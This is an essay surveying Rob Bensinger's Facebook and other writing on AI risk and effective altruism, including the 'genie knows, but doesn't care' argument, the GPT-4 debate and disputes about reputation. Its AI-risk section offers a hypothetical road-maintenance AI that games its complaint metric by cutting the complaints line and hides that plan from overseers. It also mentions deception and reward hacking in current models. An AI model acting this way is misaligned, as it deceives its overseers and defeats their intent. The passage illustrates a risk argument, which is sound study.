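# Rob Bensinger's Facebook essays and discussions on AI risk and rationality (2014–2020)

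## Rob Bensinger, his Facebook writing and what survives of it

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger of smarter-than-human AI. For years he also argued about AI, ethics and the philosophy of mind in Facebook posts and comment threads, mostly with people from two overlapping communities, rationalism and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community gathered around the website LessWrong and its aim of reasoning and deciding better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Only part of this writing is still easy to find, mostly because Bensinger copied it to LessWrong himself.

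Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. MIRI's staff think that badly aligned AGI poses such a risk.

### His job and his accounts

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*, a short profile of MIRI's chief executive, dates MIRI's founding to 2000 and credits its research with helping to establish alignment as a field. Bensinger joined in 2013, according to his MIRI staff page, *Rob Bensinger*. His job is to explain MIRI's research and strategy to outsiders. On MIRI's blog, he published research news digests, announced an FAQ page and summarised his colleague Nate Soares's case for long-term AI safety work. MIRI lists his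 own research interests as value theory and the relationship between philosophy and psychology. The surviving Facebook threads reflect those interests, with more discussion of ethics and habits of thought than of AI.

He put longer essays on a personal blog, *Nothing Is Mere*. He also has accounts on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that his posts there reflect his own views, "and not necessarily my employer's", unless he indicates otherwise. He later added that he and MIRI "agree about an awful lot". The same notice appears on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work. He also flags exceptions there, and one essay opens with a note that he largely wrote it from Soares's notes. His posts are therefore better evidence of his own views than of MIRI's.

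His job still shaped what he wrote. In 2026, after 13 years at MIRI, Bensinger complained that its long-standing fear of publishing anything that might speed up AI development had constrained everything he had written. So where he is vague about how AGI might work, he may have been holding something back.

### Facebook as a place to argue

By 2017, much rationalist and EA conversation took place on Facebook. That April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called on the community to leave for blogs and public Twitter accounts. *On Social Spaces* (2017), a reply that began as a Facebook comment and was posted on the blog *Particular Virtue*, agrees that Facebook's incentives are bad, that its news feed wastes time, and that people should put their extended thoughts on blogs. But it argues that starting a blog feels scary because it seems to require important or well-developed ideas, and many worthwhile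 thoughts start out smaller than that.

On this view, Twitter could not replace Facebook because by default anyone can read and search it. Facebook let people show a remark to some friends and hide it from others, such as an uncle or a former teacher, and hardly anyone could find the remark later. *On Social Spaces* counts the lack of a search function as an advantage for some kinds of talk. It compares Facebook threads to conversations at a party and describes them as the only place where some people feel safe enough to speak.

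Mowshowitz accepted part of this in the comments. He wrote that Facebook might still be "the only game in town" for casual and private talk, but he regarded any post that hundreds or thousands of people could see as basically public, whatever its privacy settings.

Facebook also appealed to writers because it gave them control over their threads. In 2017 and 2018, while a new team was rebuilding LessWrong, users debated whether the site could become an "archipelago" of small spaces whose owners each make their own rules. One commenter thought Facebook had that "pretty much solved", since whoever starts a thread there hosts it and can block people. The commenter also preferred Facebook because they expected LessWrong readers to nitpick.

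In 2014 a LessWrong user posted a link to Bensinger's blog essay on vegetarianism. In the replies to the post, *Rob Bensinger on Less Wrong and vegetarianism*, one reader complained about posts that contain only a link. Another objected to his claim that a vegetarian causes 1,500 fewer animals to be killed, and wanted him to write "born" instead. It's debatable whether this second objection is a nitpick, since the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who thinks a farm animal's life may be worth living.

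LessWrong's developers disagreed that Facebook was an archipelago. A Facebook host could not display house rules beside the comments, and readers could not vote a bad comment down. The host's mother, college friends and rationalist friends all commented in the same thread, with different ideas of good manners. One developer had seen hosts complain about norms far more often than they set or enforced any. A good idea in one person's thread also had no way to reach a central conversation that everybody followed.

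Old Facebook posts were also hard to find. One Facebook user wrote on LessWrong that a friend had looked for an old status to show somebody and had given up. The blogger Jeff Kaufman partly solved this problem by mirroring Facebook comments on his own site, but few people did the same.

The debate later turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and founder of LessWrong, who had used Facebook as a kind of blog for some years. A critic asked why he didn't publish on a real blog and paste the full text into Facebook as well. He would then have a permanent copy that people could search and link to, and he would keep his whole audience. Defenders of Facebook answered that the discussion would end up there anyway, because the readers were there, and that Yudkowsky wanted to be able to block people easily. They also thought that the small text box and cluttered page made posts look low-effort,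 which freed people to write things they otherwise wouldn't have, but the critic suspected that this was a just-so story.

The critics were right about archiving, as the state of Bensinger's own record shows. The claim about low effort is harder to test, though his reasons for copying threads the way he did give it some support.

### From Facebook to LessWrong

Bensinger ended up doing roughly the reverse of what the critic had proposed. He wrote on Facebook first and later copied some of his writing to a permanent site. Most of these cross-posts went into his shortform feed, a LessWrong page where a user posts notes too brief or rough for a full article. He introduced it as a repository for "miscellaneous short things" and invited other people to start their own threads there.

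The copies usually open with a line giving their origin, such as "From an April 2019 Facebook discussion", followed by the exchange, with each speaker named. Bensinger marks his cuts with dots in square brackets and sometimes adds corrections. In the April 2019 thread on veganism, he had credited one argument to the researcher Katja Grace, but in a bracketed update he reassigns it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

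Bensinger took more care with a thread on tarot and psychedelics, which he copied into a LessWrong comment. He added a line of context, left one speaker anonymous, and noted under most of the comments who had endorsed them. These notes show that he agreed with several remarks he never replied to, which an ordinary transcript would have left out.

One LessWrong reader liked Bensinger's long comment on veganism enough to suggest that he polish it into a full post. Bensinger declined, explaining that cross-posting appealed to him partly because he could "keep it timeboxed by treating it as an artifact of something I already said", that is, limit it to a fixed amount of time. He added that somebody else could make a prettier post out of it.

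That is a sensible way for a busy person to get things written down, and it suggests that the casual feel of Facebook mattered to him. The drawback for later readers is that he chose what to copy. A thread that went badly for him, or that merely bored him, probably had less chance of reaching LessWrong, and a later change of mind shows up only if he happened to add it. But the copies are better evidence of what he thought in April 2019 than a tidy essay written three years later would be, because he rewrote so little.

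### The surviving texts and their dates

The shortform feed is not a Facebook archive. Copies from Twitter sit beside copies from Facebook, and beside notes that he wrote for LessWrong itself, such as an announcement about a glossary. The main texts with a known venue, including a few from his blog and the EA Forum, are these:

| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Blog | Vegetarianism and LessWrong's users |
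| February 2017 | Blog | Replies to objections against his view of consciousness |
| February, probably 2019 | Facebook | Why beauty might matter even if nobody sees it |
| April 2019 | Facebook | Veganism, and what EA should want to be known for |
| April 2019 | Facebook | "Sovereignty", or trusting oneself to reason about one's own life |
| September 2019 | EA Forum shortform | Whether humans suffer more than other animals |
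| Undated | Facebook | Whether people judge violence by weak groups more harshly |
| Undated, late 2019 at the earliest | Twitter | Illusionism about consciousness |
| Undated | Twitter | The case for AI risk, in steps |
| Undated | Twitter | Whether "singularity" is still a useful word |
| October, probably 2021 | Facebook | Tarot and psychedelics |

Bensinger introduced his Facebook comment on beauty as one he "wrote in February", without giving the year. He probably meant February 2019, since people who write that normally mean the most recent February and several other entries in the feed come from 2019. A later year would also fit.

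The tarot thread is dated October 13 to 17, again without a year. Bensinger linked in it to an article from September 2019, so the thread can't be earlier than October 2019. It is most likely from 2021, because LessWrong users spent the second half of that October arguing about mental health in the circles around MIRI, and Bensinger joined in and introduced the Facebook thread as a "related" conversation. If so, the thread came after the main period of his Facebook writing and should not count as evidence of what he thought in 2019.

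Bensinger appears to have switched from Facebook to Twitter (now X) sometime between late 2021 and 2024, after a long period of using both. He may have been arguing on Twitter by about 2020, since the exchange on illusionism, the view that felt experience only seems to exist, links to a review of a book from late 2019. He was still using Facebook in October 2021, if the likely year for the tarot thread is correct. After that, he put some of this kind of writing into full LessWrong posts. He published 20 of them between December 2021 and December 2024, many about AGI, and one from January 2022 returned to diet and animal welfare, the subject of the April 2019 thread. By 2024 he was using Twitter to criticise how Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, talked about AI risk. By 2026 he was writing long replies on Twitter and then copying them to LessWrong, as he had once done with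 Facebook comments.

Twitter suited quick remarks less well, much as *On Social Spaces* had predicted when it called the site "more of a stage". In 2026 Bensinger posted a short follow-up to someone who had asked why he was unsure whether EA had done more good than harm on AI risk. He made it a separate tweet so that it wouldn't be buried in an existing discussion. Without the earlier conversation, it read as a harsher attack on EA than he had intended, and he apologised for leaving out the context.

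## His arguments about AI risk

None of Bensinger's surviving Facebook texts from 2014 to 2020 is about AI risk, so this section relies on his writing elsewhere that has a known date. His best-known argument is in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 LessWrong essay. He was answering people who expected a superintelligent AI, one far smarter than any human, to be safe by default. They reasoned that any AI clever enough to be much of a threat would understand what its makers meant and do it.

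### Understanding and caring

Bensinger argued that a superintelligence would understand what its makers wanted but would not necessarily do it. Programmers have to give an AI its goals early, while they can still control it and before it can work out what people really want. When it later becomes smart enough to learn what they had in mind, it still judges every option by the goals it already has, including the option of changing those goals. Learning what people wanted therefore gives it no reason to want the same thing. The hard part, he thought, is giving it the right goals at the start, when it is still too limited to help.

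Suppose a city builds an AI to maintain its roads and scores it by how few complaints come in. At first the AI fixes potholes, because that is the best way it knows to reduce complaints. Years later it understands people well enough to see that the council wanted good roads and only used complaints as a rough measure. It also sees that disconnecting the complaints line would bring complaints to zero. It could change its own goal to "good roads", but that would lead to more complaints than disconnecting the line, so it doesn't. Its understanding of the council mostly helps it hide its plan to disconnect the line until nobody can stop it.

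The road AI pursues the city's goal all too exactly. It isn't hostile or disobedient, though the essay's title can suggest a genie that understands a wish and refuses to grant it. Telling the AI to do what its makers really mean doesn't help much, because they would first have to know how to make it care about that, which is the problem they started with.

### What GPT-4 changed

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could follow instructions and sensibly answer most everyday moral questions. People soon asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they had before. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that they should. He added that he was not claiming MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand human values.

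Barnett split the problem into two tasks, finding a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person can, and getting an AI to act on it. He thought MIRI had called both tasks hard. Its staff had stressed for years that human values are complex, and that a powerful AI would exploit whatever a description of them left out. GPT-4 went a long way towards completing the first task, because anyone could describe an outcome to it in plain English and ask whether it was good. It mattered to Barnett that the model wrote out its answer, because engineers can build on a written answer, while knowledge of human values buried in a model's internal numbers is hard to use.

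In Barnett's summary of the dispute, MIRI's side replies with the title of Bensinger's essay, saying that they had always expected AIs to understand people and that GPT-4's understanding is little evidence of what it cares about. Some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant the answers an ordinary person would give to ordinary moral questions, while MIRI meant something closer to what humanity would want if it knew much more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 can tell you to get a woman in labour to hospital when your car has a flat tyre, but that doesn't show it could choose a good future for a civilisation. If a much stronger AI set out to maximise GPT-4's approval, it might find some bizarre outcome that GPT-4 rated highly by mistake.

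Barnett thought this unfairly raised the original standard, since hardly any human can describe the ideal civilisation either. He added that an AI with common-sense morals wouldn't rush to build one, but would avoid doing anything drastic and irreversible and would work out with people what to do next.

Barnett seems right in his narrow claim that if describing human values was ever a large part of the difficulty of aligning AI, some of that difficulty has gone. He explicitly did not challenge Bensinger's central point that a model may be able to describe good behaviour without having it as a goal.

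But GPT-4 does weaken the first step of the 2013 argument, in which the AI gets its goals before it understands people. Language models learn a great deal about human wishes from text before their developers train them to be helpful. This is a better starting position than the one in Bensinger's essay, because the developers can try to give the model a goal based on a concept it already has. They may still fail, because training rewards behaviour, and quite different motives can produce the same behaviour while people are watching.

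Critics have also made a stronger claim, that today's models both understand what users intend and carry it out. That is some evidence about whether the models care what users want, or at least about whatever plays the role of caring in a language model. How strong the evidence is depends on whether the good behaviour lasts once an AI is too capable for people to check its work, and GPT-4 was too weak for its behaviour to settle that.

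### Whether the argument depends on the type of AI

Some critics think the 2013 essay is out of date. They read it as assuming that programmers write an AI's goals by hand as an explicit formula, which nobody does with a language model. In late 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum post *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* raised a similar complaint by quoting Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier wrote that MIRI was telling the same story as in 2008, although the technology had changed completely since then. She also pointed out that the most advanced AIs learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

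The same user recalled arguing on Facebook with Yudkowsky and Bensinger in about 2016 to 2018, and claimed that Yudkowsky had once considered symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, a better route to AGI than deep learning. In January 2026 the user found the old Facebook comments and added a warning that the recollections had got important details wrong and that readers should treat them as unreliable. So there is decent evidence that Bensinger took part in such exchanges, but the user's original account is not a reliable guide to what he said in them.

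Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who was careful not to speak for Yudkowsky, replied in the fundraiser's comments that the type of AI had never been crucial, because it is far easier to build a powerful AI that doesn't care about people than one that does, however it is built. Sabien argued that deep learning makes things worse because developers grow these systems through training and don't understand them as they would something they had designed. Sabien also thought that the deception, hacking and "brittle proxies" in current models bore out what MIRI had been predicting for years. A brittle proxy is a stand-in for the real goal that stops matching it when a system optimizes hard for the proxy, like the complaint count in the road example.

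Sabien has a point, because the road example also works if the city trains its AI on complaint numbers without writing any formula. The reply is weaker on Collier's point about human writing. Even if most possible minds would be indifferent to people, developers don't pick one at random. The risk depends on which minds this kind of training tends to produce, and that depends on how deep learning works, which is what the critics wanted MIRI to discuss.

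### How likely disaster is

In 2013, Bensinger argued that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous unless someone learned how to make it care. He did not estimate in that argument the odds that people would learn this in time. Much of the public debate in the following years was about those odds and whether MIRI could improve them.

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews came back from an effective altruism conference worried that the case for AI safety rested on tiny, unknowable probabilities. His worry was about expected value, the sum of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the future could hold 10<sup>50</sup> lives, a figure chosen only for illustration, then a donation with a 10<sup>-15</sup> chance of saving that future saves 10<sup>35</sup> lives in expectation, while one with a 10<sup>-50</sup> chance saves a single life. Nobody can tell two such small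 chances apart, so the calculation can support almost any conclusion. Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward.

Ryan Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, answered that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years before. Yudkowsky had come up with the thought experiment as an unsolved puzzle, not a reason to donate. Carey also thought Matthews had given no reason to put the chance of useful safety research below even one in a hundred. People already accept much longer odds in politics, where a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election is between one in 100,000 and one in ten million.

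A commenter replied that Matthews was describing what people at the conference told him, and had never attributed the argument to MIRI. That seems fair to Matthews, but his charge still doesn't apply to Bensinger's essay. Bensinger treats disaster as the normal result of building a superintelligence carelessly, so his argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability. MIRI's case was weaker on whether research would help. Carey admitted this when a commenter asked for evidence that anyone could change the outcome. He called that question "harder" and noted that none of the field's achievements so far showed how to make a safe AI.

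Two years later, Jeff Kaufman spent most of July trying to settle the matter by talking to researchers. Their views ranged from thinking superintelligence was overwhelmingly likely to go badly to thinking it was overwhelmingly likely to go well. His write-up, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), covers MIRI's programme, which sought a mathematical account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. MIRI reasoned that even small design mistakes in a very advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that engineers without such an account would make many of them.

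Most machine learning researchers who knew of this work doubted that theory could make progress without real systems to test it on. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Kaufman that the work probably wasn't progress, since nobody could tell whether it was. Kaufman shared the doubt about theory but ended up undecided about whether AI risk should be a high priority.

MIRI's researchers were already pessimistic about the main alternative. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was working on keeping a learning system safe through human feedback. In April 2017, in the comments on Ben Hoffman's essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50" and described MIRI's answer as "obviously not". He believed that everyone on MIRI's research staff thought it would be exceptionally hard to control arbitrarily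 powerful systems this way, and that most thought it beyond human ability. Another commenter said Soares thought the alternatives looked harder than what MIRI was trying to do. So in 2017 MIRI still considered its own approach more promising.

MIRI later lost most of that hope. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says that technical research was MIRI's main focus until about 2022, and that it has since turned to warning the public and policymakers. Sabien said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". Sabien still counts the earlier mathematical work as a success, because many of its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. But that work did not produce a way to build a safe superintelligence, and on that question the doubts Kaufman reported have held up well.

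By May 2023 Bensinger was writing about why he expected disaster. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a standard statement of "the argument for AGI ruin", with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger responded with a post whose title calls the argument "artificially structured". He explained that people come to expect ruin because many separate lines of evidence have each raised their estimate of the danger, not because of "a crisp deductive argument".

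That is a change from 2013, when Bensinger defended a single chain of reasoning, and it affects the GPT-4 dispute. If the case rests on many lines of evidence, Barnett can be right about one of them and Bensinger can reasonably change his view only a little. But this also makes it hard for critics to tell what would change his view a lot.

MIRI's position had become even blunter by the end of 2025. In its fundraiser, it quoted the book's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Critics who had once complained that the probabilities were too small to take seriously now complained that they were too high. One commenter on the fundraiser accused MIRI of defending the modest claim that superintelligence will be hard to make safe while publishing the much stronger claim that it will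 almost certainly kill everyone, but Sabien saw no conflict between the two.

The book's claim shares the core of the 2013 essay, because it also depends on nobody knowing how to make a superintelligence care about people. The remedy changed most. In 2013 Bensinger argued for solving that problem before anyone built such an AI. MIRI now wants governments to stop the race to build one, and says the situation is "not hopeless" because governments can still do this.

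## Reputation and truth-seeking in effective altruism and the rationalist community

Two of Bensinger's surviving Facebook threads are about how much a community should care what people think of it. One is about whether effective altruists should be vegan, and the other about whether rationalists should put up with tarot and psychedelics. In both, he gave more weight to what is true and what works than to appearances. But in 2014 he had argued that effective altruists should go vegan partly because of how it would look.

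### The 2014 case for veganism

Bensinger made that case in two blog essays, "Inhuman Altruism" and "Revenge of the Meat People". He wanted many more EAs and rationalists to go vegan, because he expected future generations to see factory farming much as people now see nineteenth-century slavery. Looking back in 2019, he thought he had conflated two arguments.

One argument for veganism was about reputation. Veganism takes effort and other people notice it, so a group that adopts it shows that its members will make sacrifices for their conclusions. The effort makes the signal believable, since someone who only enjoyed talking about ethics wouldn't bother.

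The other argument relied on an ideal advisor, an imagined person who sees a question more clearly than you do and whose verdict you try to guess. Bensinger used future people as his advisors. He thought the arguments against eating meat were strong but didn't feel strong to people who live among meat-eaters. To correct for this, he imagined how later generations will feel.

One of the essays, probably "Inhuman Altruism", called the intellectual case against meat-eating "pretty air-tight". In the replies to *Rob Bensinger on Less Wrong and vegetarianism*, one LessWrong reader objected that this confused values with logic. A response that reads like Bensinger's own narrowed the claim to people who already lean towards compassion or effective altruism. Another reader agreed that the essay's hypothetical 20% chance that hurting a cow is as bad as hurting a human would be reason enough to give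 up beef, but thought the real chance was about zero. A third suspected that vegetarianism was mostly group signalling, which is an awkward complaint for Bensinger because one of his two arguments recommended it as a signal.

### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace published a detailed response in November 2014. She thought vegetarians asked the wrong question by comparing an animal's suffering with the pleasure of eating it, and that an effective altruist should ask whether the same sacrifice could do more good elsewhere.

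Grace worked this out for a meal containing 200 calories of chicken. That is about a quarter of a bird, and a broiler chicken lives for at most seven weeks, so the meal causes roughly 12.5 days of chicken life. She assumed that the bird suffers throughout and, to be generous to vegetarians, that a chicken's day matters as much as a human's. Based on estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, a donor could give somebody 12.5 extra days of good life for $1.94 to $5.49. By her reasoning, anyone who would pay more than that to have the chicken should eat it and make up for the harm with a donation.

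Grace then reduced the price with six quick guesses of her own:

| Reason for the reduction | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| Chickens have small brains | 0.05 |
| Buying chicken raises its price, so other people eat less | 0.5 |
| Growing vegetables also harms animals | 0.9 |
| Rough estimates of benefits tend to shrink on closer checking | 0.9 |
| The animals' lives may be worth living | 0.2 |
| Helping animals does little for the long-term future | 0.1 |

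Multiplied together, these come to about 0.0004, which lowers the price of the meal to less than a quarter of a cent. Her conclusion doesn't depend on all six, because the reduction for brain size alone leaves a price of 10 to 27 cents, which plenty of people would pay. But somebody who thinks a chicken's suffering matters nearly as much as a person's will get a very different answer.

One commenter on the essay complained that Grace had listed six considerations against vegetarianism and none for it. She had left out, for example, that the inconvenience shrinks as people get used to the diet. The commenter also doubted that people really swap one sacrifice for another. This seems to me the most serious problem, since the swap does no good if the meat-eater never makes the extra donation. Grace answered that people have to make the swap deliberately, for instance by fixing their charity budget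 in advance. The blog post *Ethical diets* (2015) objects instead that the meat-eaters in this debate "appear to underestimate the long-term effects of their actions". If that is right, Grace's last reduction is much too steep.

Grace's calculation leaves out the value of veganism as a signal, although she listed signalling among the reasons someone might still abstain. Another commenter argued that not eating meat starts conversations about animals at almost every shared meal. Somebody answered that this is only a reason to avoid meat in company. Bensinger's reputational argument also applies at home if people would think worse of a vegan who eats chicken in private, which they probably would.

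### The April 2019 thread

The 2019 discussion grew out of the comments on *Reasons to eat meat*, a satirical EA Forum post that defends eating meat with the excuses EAs give for buying luxuries or supporting ineffective charities. Its serious point is that EAs who demand veganism but ask for only modest donations are inconsistent, because giving more to effective charities probably does more good for the same sacrifice.

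A commenter added that beef cattle, especially grass-fed ones, might have lives worth living. They live for about three years, compared with six or seven weeks for a broiler chicken, and spend much of that time grazing. If their lives are good on balance, eating more beef means more good lives, and campaigners can keep pushing for reforms to improve them. The commenter also suggested that beef farming destroys forest and so reduces the number of wild animals, whose lives may be worse than those of cattle.

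Bensinger shared the comment on Facebook and wrote that he loved "how EA does veganism / animal welfare things". He was pleased to see people reason carefully, and in unexpected directions, about how to help others, but he wasn't recommending beef.

A participant objected that even if the reasoning was right in a narrow sense, acting on it would make EAs less credible when they campaigned for animals. The participant thought it mattered more in the long run to spread the idea that an animal's suffering counts whatever its species.

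Bensinger replied that EA should instead want to be known for analysing moral questions at great length and then acting on the answers, for taking strange ideas seriously, and for caring more about its real impact than about "good PR or moral signaling". He added that it was probably too late for EAs to agree on their moral priorities without publicly discussing odd subjects such as wild animal suffering.

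This is still an argument about reputation, but it appeals to people who admire unusual reasoning, while the objector was thinking of people who might hear that EAs recommend beef and stop listening. Anyone can claim to follow arguments wherever they lead, so Bensinger's preferred reputation also needs some proof behind it. An argument for eating more beef is poor proof because acting on it requires no sacrifice from a beef-eater, whereas going vegan requires some.

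He answered that last point with an argument he credited to Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. They argued that EA is distinctive because its members think carefully about expected value and put their energy where it will do the most good. If EAs spend that energy on their diets to impress people, they damage the reputation they are trying to build. I think this is a good argument against a campaign to make every EA vegan. It is a weaker argument against someone being vegan if they find the diet easy, since it then takes little of their energy.

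### Why he stopped trusting his test

Even after accepting this, Bensinger felt drawn to the idea that history would judge meat-eaters as participants in an atrocity. By then he meant it as a moral argument, not one about reputation. He thought it might be wrong to take part in factory farming, even for someone who spends the rest of their life fighting it. A commenter on Grace's essay had made a similar point by asking whether a donation that saves one life would excuse shooting someone else.

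By 2019 he found the idea less convincing, for two reasons. He had changed his estimates of which species are conscious and which farm animals have lives worse than no life at all. He had also noticed a flaw in his test. When he imagined future generations, he changed which acts society condemned but assumed that people would still be most horrified by the same kinds of act as people today.

His example was Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism and defended the interests of animals long before most people did. Bensinger thought a person would be more likely to arrive at Bentham's views by imagining extremely reasonable future people, who condemn things in proportion to the strength of the arguments against them, than by comparing the present with what people already find atrocious about the past. He didn't know how Bentham had reached his conclusions and asked whether any readers did,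 so the example only illustrates the flaw.

Bensinger then described a society that is horrified above all by bad decisions. Its members would react to someone who knowingly works on the wrong cause as people now react to the worst events in the news. An EA who eats chicken might shock them less than one who spends hours on vegan recipes instead of more important work. He thought such blame would make some sense, because people control their reasoning more directly than results.

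The new test avoids the old mistake but is much less useful. Bensinger had wanted future generations to correct his feelings where the arguments failed to move him. People who simply agree with the best arguments can't warn someone who has misjudged which arguments are best, and misjudging them is a real danger when one of the conclusions lets you keep eating what you like. He noticed part of this himself, remarking that the new version comes close to just advising people to do whatever is best.

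He still thought the chance that farmed chickens and cattle suffer immensely was high enough to be worth "massively worrying about", but he had lost much of his confidence that EAs and rationalists should all go vegan in response.

### Tarot and psychedelics

The other thread, probably from 2021, started after someone wrote in a dating ad in a rationalist space that they liked tarot, and rationalists objected. One participant had learned to read tarot from other rationalists. Yudkowsky asked if anyone had ideas for stopping that, and Bensinger endorsed the question.

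The participant guessed that the worry was about optics. Bensinger thought that would be a much weaker objection than bad reasoning or false conclusions, and that it might even count in tarot's favour. He wrote that rationalists should care about "truth and winning", not about matching the popular image of a rational person. He wanted to know what exactly tarot fails at. Calling something "woo" (slang for mystical or pseudoscientific practices) doesn't answer that. Someone might use the cards like a coin toss, to notice which result they were hoping for.

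Yudkowsky wanted the community not to tolerate woo or psychedelics as a norm within its subgroups, and his objection wasn't about optics either. He had repeatedly heard of a person or small group pressing woo or psychedelics on others, and then heard a few years later that things had gone badly wrong. He worried most about groups with a leader who recruits others. He knew of many people who had taken psychedelics a few times without such a leader and come to no harm, but woo seemed to him to end worse even for people on their own. He admitted that he was less likely to hear about people who had tried these things by themselves.

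Aella, a blogger who runs large online surveys, suspected that woo was a symptom rather than the cause. She compared people who take up woo to religious people who start drinking and later lose their faith. If doubt led them to drink, alcohol is no threat to the faith of a believer who has no doubts. She agreed that people interested in woo are more likely to go astray, but thought that many people could enjoy it harmlessly.

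Bensinger's own argument against psychedelics started from an article on the blog *Slate Star Codex* suggesting that the drugs may permanently loosen a person's priors, the assumptions they use to interpret new evidence. He argued that this might help someone with terrible judgement, but if rationalists have unusually good priors, loosening them should make their judgement more like everybody else's. He compared this to advice from Jim Babcock, a LessWrong developer, that people whose lives are going very well shouldn't experiment with new diets, because they might break something that works.

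Babcock disagreed with this account of psychedelics. He thought LSD temporarily lets people change their own minds in powerful ways, which can be very good but takes great care. Yudkowsky disliked that description because he thought the drugs affect the brain in ways nobody understands, and that nobody could reliably predict who would be harmed. Babcock answered that Yudkowsky was probably overlooking the many people who use psychedelics with neutral or mildly good results and never mention it. He also blamed much of the harm on carelessness. At the Burning Man festival, he had seen people choose doses while intoxicated and take unfamiliar substances on a friend's word.

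Better data could settle much of this. Suppose Yudkowsky knows of ten people who took psychedelics and later developed serious problems. If only 20 people in the community took them, that is alarming. If 1,000 did, and ten in every 1,000 non-users developed such problems too, his cases are no evidence of harm. An anonymous participant made the same point about base rates, though only in defence of psychedelics. A survey that also reached the discreet users would test Babcock's guess about them and show whether careful users do better than careless ones.

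Aella's idea is harder to test, because people who are already drifting may be the ones who seek out woo. Researchers would have to record people's beliefs beforehand and compare those who started out alike. To test Bensinger's idea, they could measure how well people judge evidence before and after taking the drug, but they would need a comparison group that took nothing. People chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower the second time even without the drug, because some of them were lucky the first time.

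The community could not use a survey to decide how much risk to tolerate, or whether misuse by a few leaders is reason enough to discourage a practice that is harmless for most people. Bensinger left these questions open in the thread. He endorsed both Yudkowsky's call for a norm against woo and psychedelics and Aella's comment arguing that a norm of harmless use could be fine.

### Reputation after FTX

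EAs had a much bigger reason to think about their reputation after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a court later convicted him of fraud.

In 2024 Bensinger asked on the EA Forum why EA still hadn't investigated its own part in the affair. *All of RobBensinger's Comments + Replies*, the forum's list of his comments, shows him changing his view as people answered. Someone involved in the early response blamed a lack of time and practical difficulties. Habryka thought fear of bad publicity explained a lot of it, because people believed a badly run inquiry would be worse than none. Bensinger then learned that the UK's charity regulator was still investigating a central EA charity, which made the silence much less mysterious to him. He still suspected that EA's leaders underestimated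 how much the silence was harming them.

Bensinger discussed reputation more generally in a comment about whether EA groups should buy attractive event venues, where he summarized Habryka's view as he understood it. A naive person buys the venue because EAs need places to meet. A slightly less naive person refuses because EAs should look frugal. Someone who has thought further buys it because it is worth more to show that EAs will do unpopular things when the direct benefits are clear than to look frugal. Bensinger added that people can often tell when a group is managing its image, and then discount what they see.

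He had recommended the same reputation in the beef thread, but without this reason why chasing approval can fail. Habryka, though, thought that someone who stays naive and looks only at direct benefits will lie whenever lying seems useful, so the approach also needs a strong commitment to honesty. In another comment, Bensinger called it normal to care about one's reputation and gave the example of washing the dishes so that a roommate won't think you're a slob.

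### The 2026 dispute over EA and AI companies

By 2026 Bensinger thought EA's caution about its image was doing harm on AI risk. He gave only about a 55% chance that EA's overall effect on that risk had been positive. Asked what EAs had done wrong, he pointed to the money and staff they had provided early on to two leading AI companies. He called the support that Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, had given OpenAI "a disaster", and complained that much of EA now served as a source of recruits for Anthropic. He also thought people around both organisations had got used to sounding reassuring when they should have been plain about the danger.

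The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Alexander wrote that they didn't call the situation hopeless because they didn't believe it was. He also thought MIRI itself would have benefited from more strategy around 2010, when its talk of superintelligence helped interest the founders and funders of today's AI companies. Bensinger called that story a myth and doubted that MIRI had sped up AI development on balance.

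Bensinger's better reply was that Anthropic's candour should be judged by its average public statement, with the statements it promotes most counting for most, since almost anyone who worries about AI has said something alarming at some point. Amodei had given the 25% figure because an interviewer asked for it on stage, and at the time Anthropic had no comparable warning on its front page. Bensinger thought Anthropic was careful "in exactly the wrong direction", because it worried more about sounding alarmist than about sounding as if everything was under control, though he didn't object to companies choosing their words carefully. His standard is fair. He and Alexander mostly traded examples, but somebody could apply the standard by showing a sample of the company's statements to ordinary readers and asking how dangerous they now think AI is.

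They also disagreed about what to compare Anthropic with. Alexander thought that without it, the race would be between companies that cared much less about safety. Bensinger remembered hearing a similar case for OpenAI, when people told MIRI to support it because they distrusted the head of DeepMind. He thought people around Open Philanthropy had proved bad at distinguishing a company slightly better than its rivals from one good enough to succeed. Both could be right, because a company can be less reckless than its rivals and still be too reckless.

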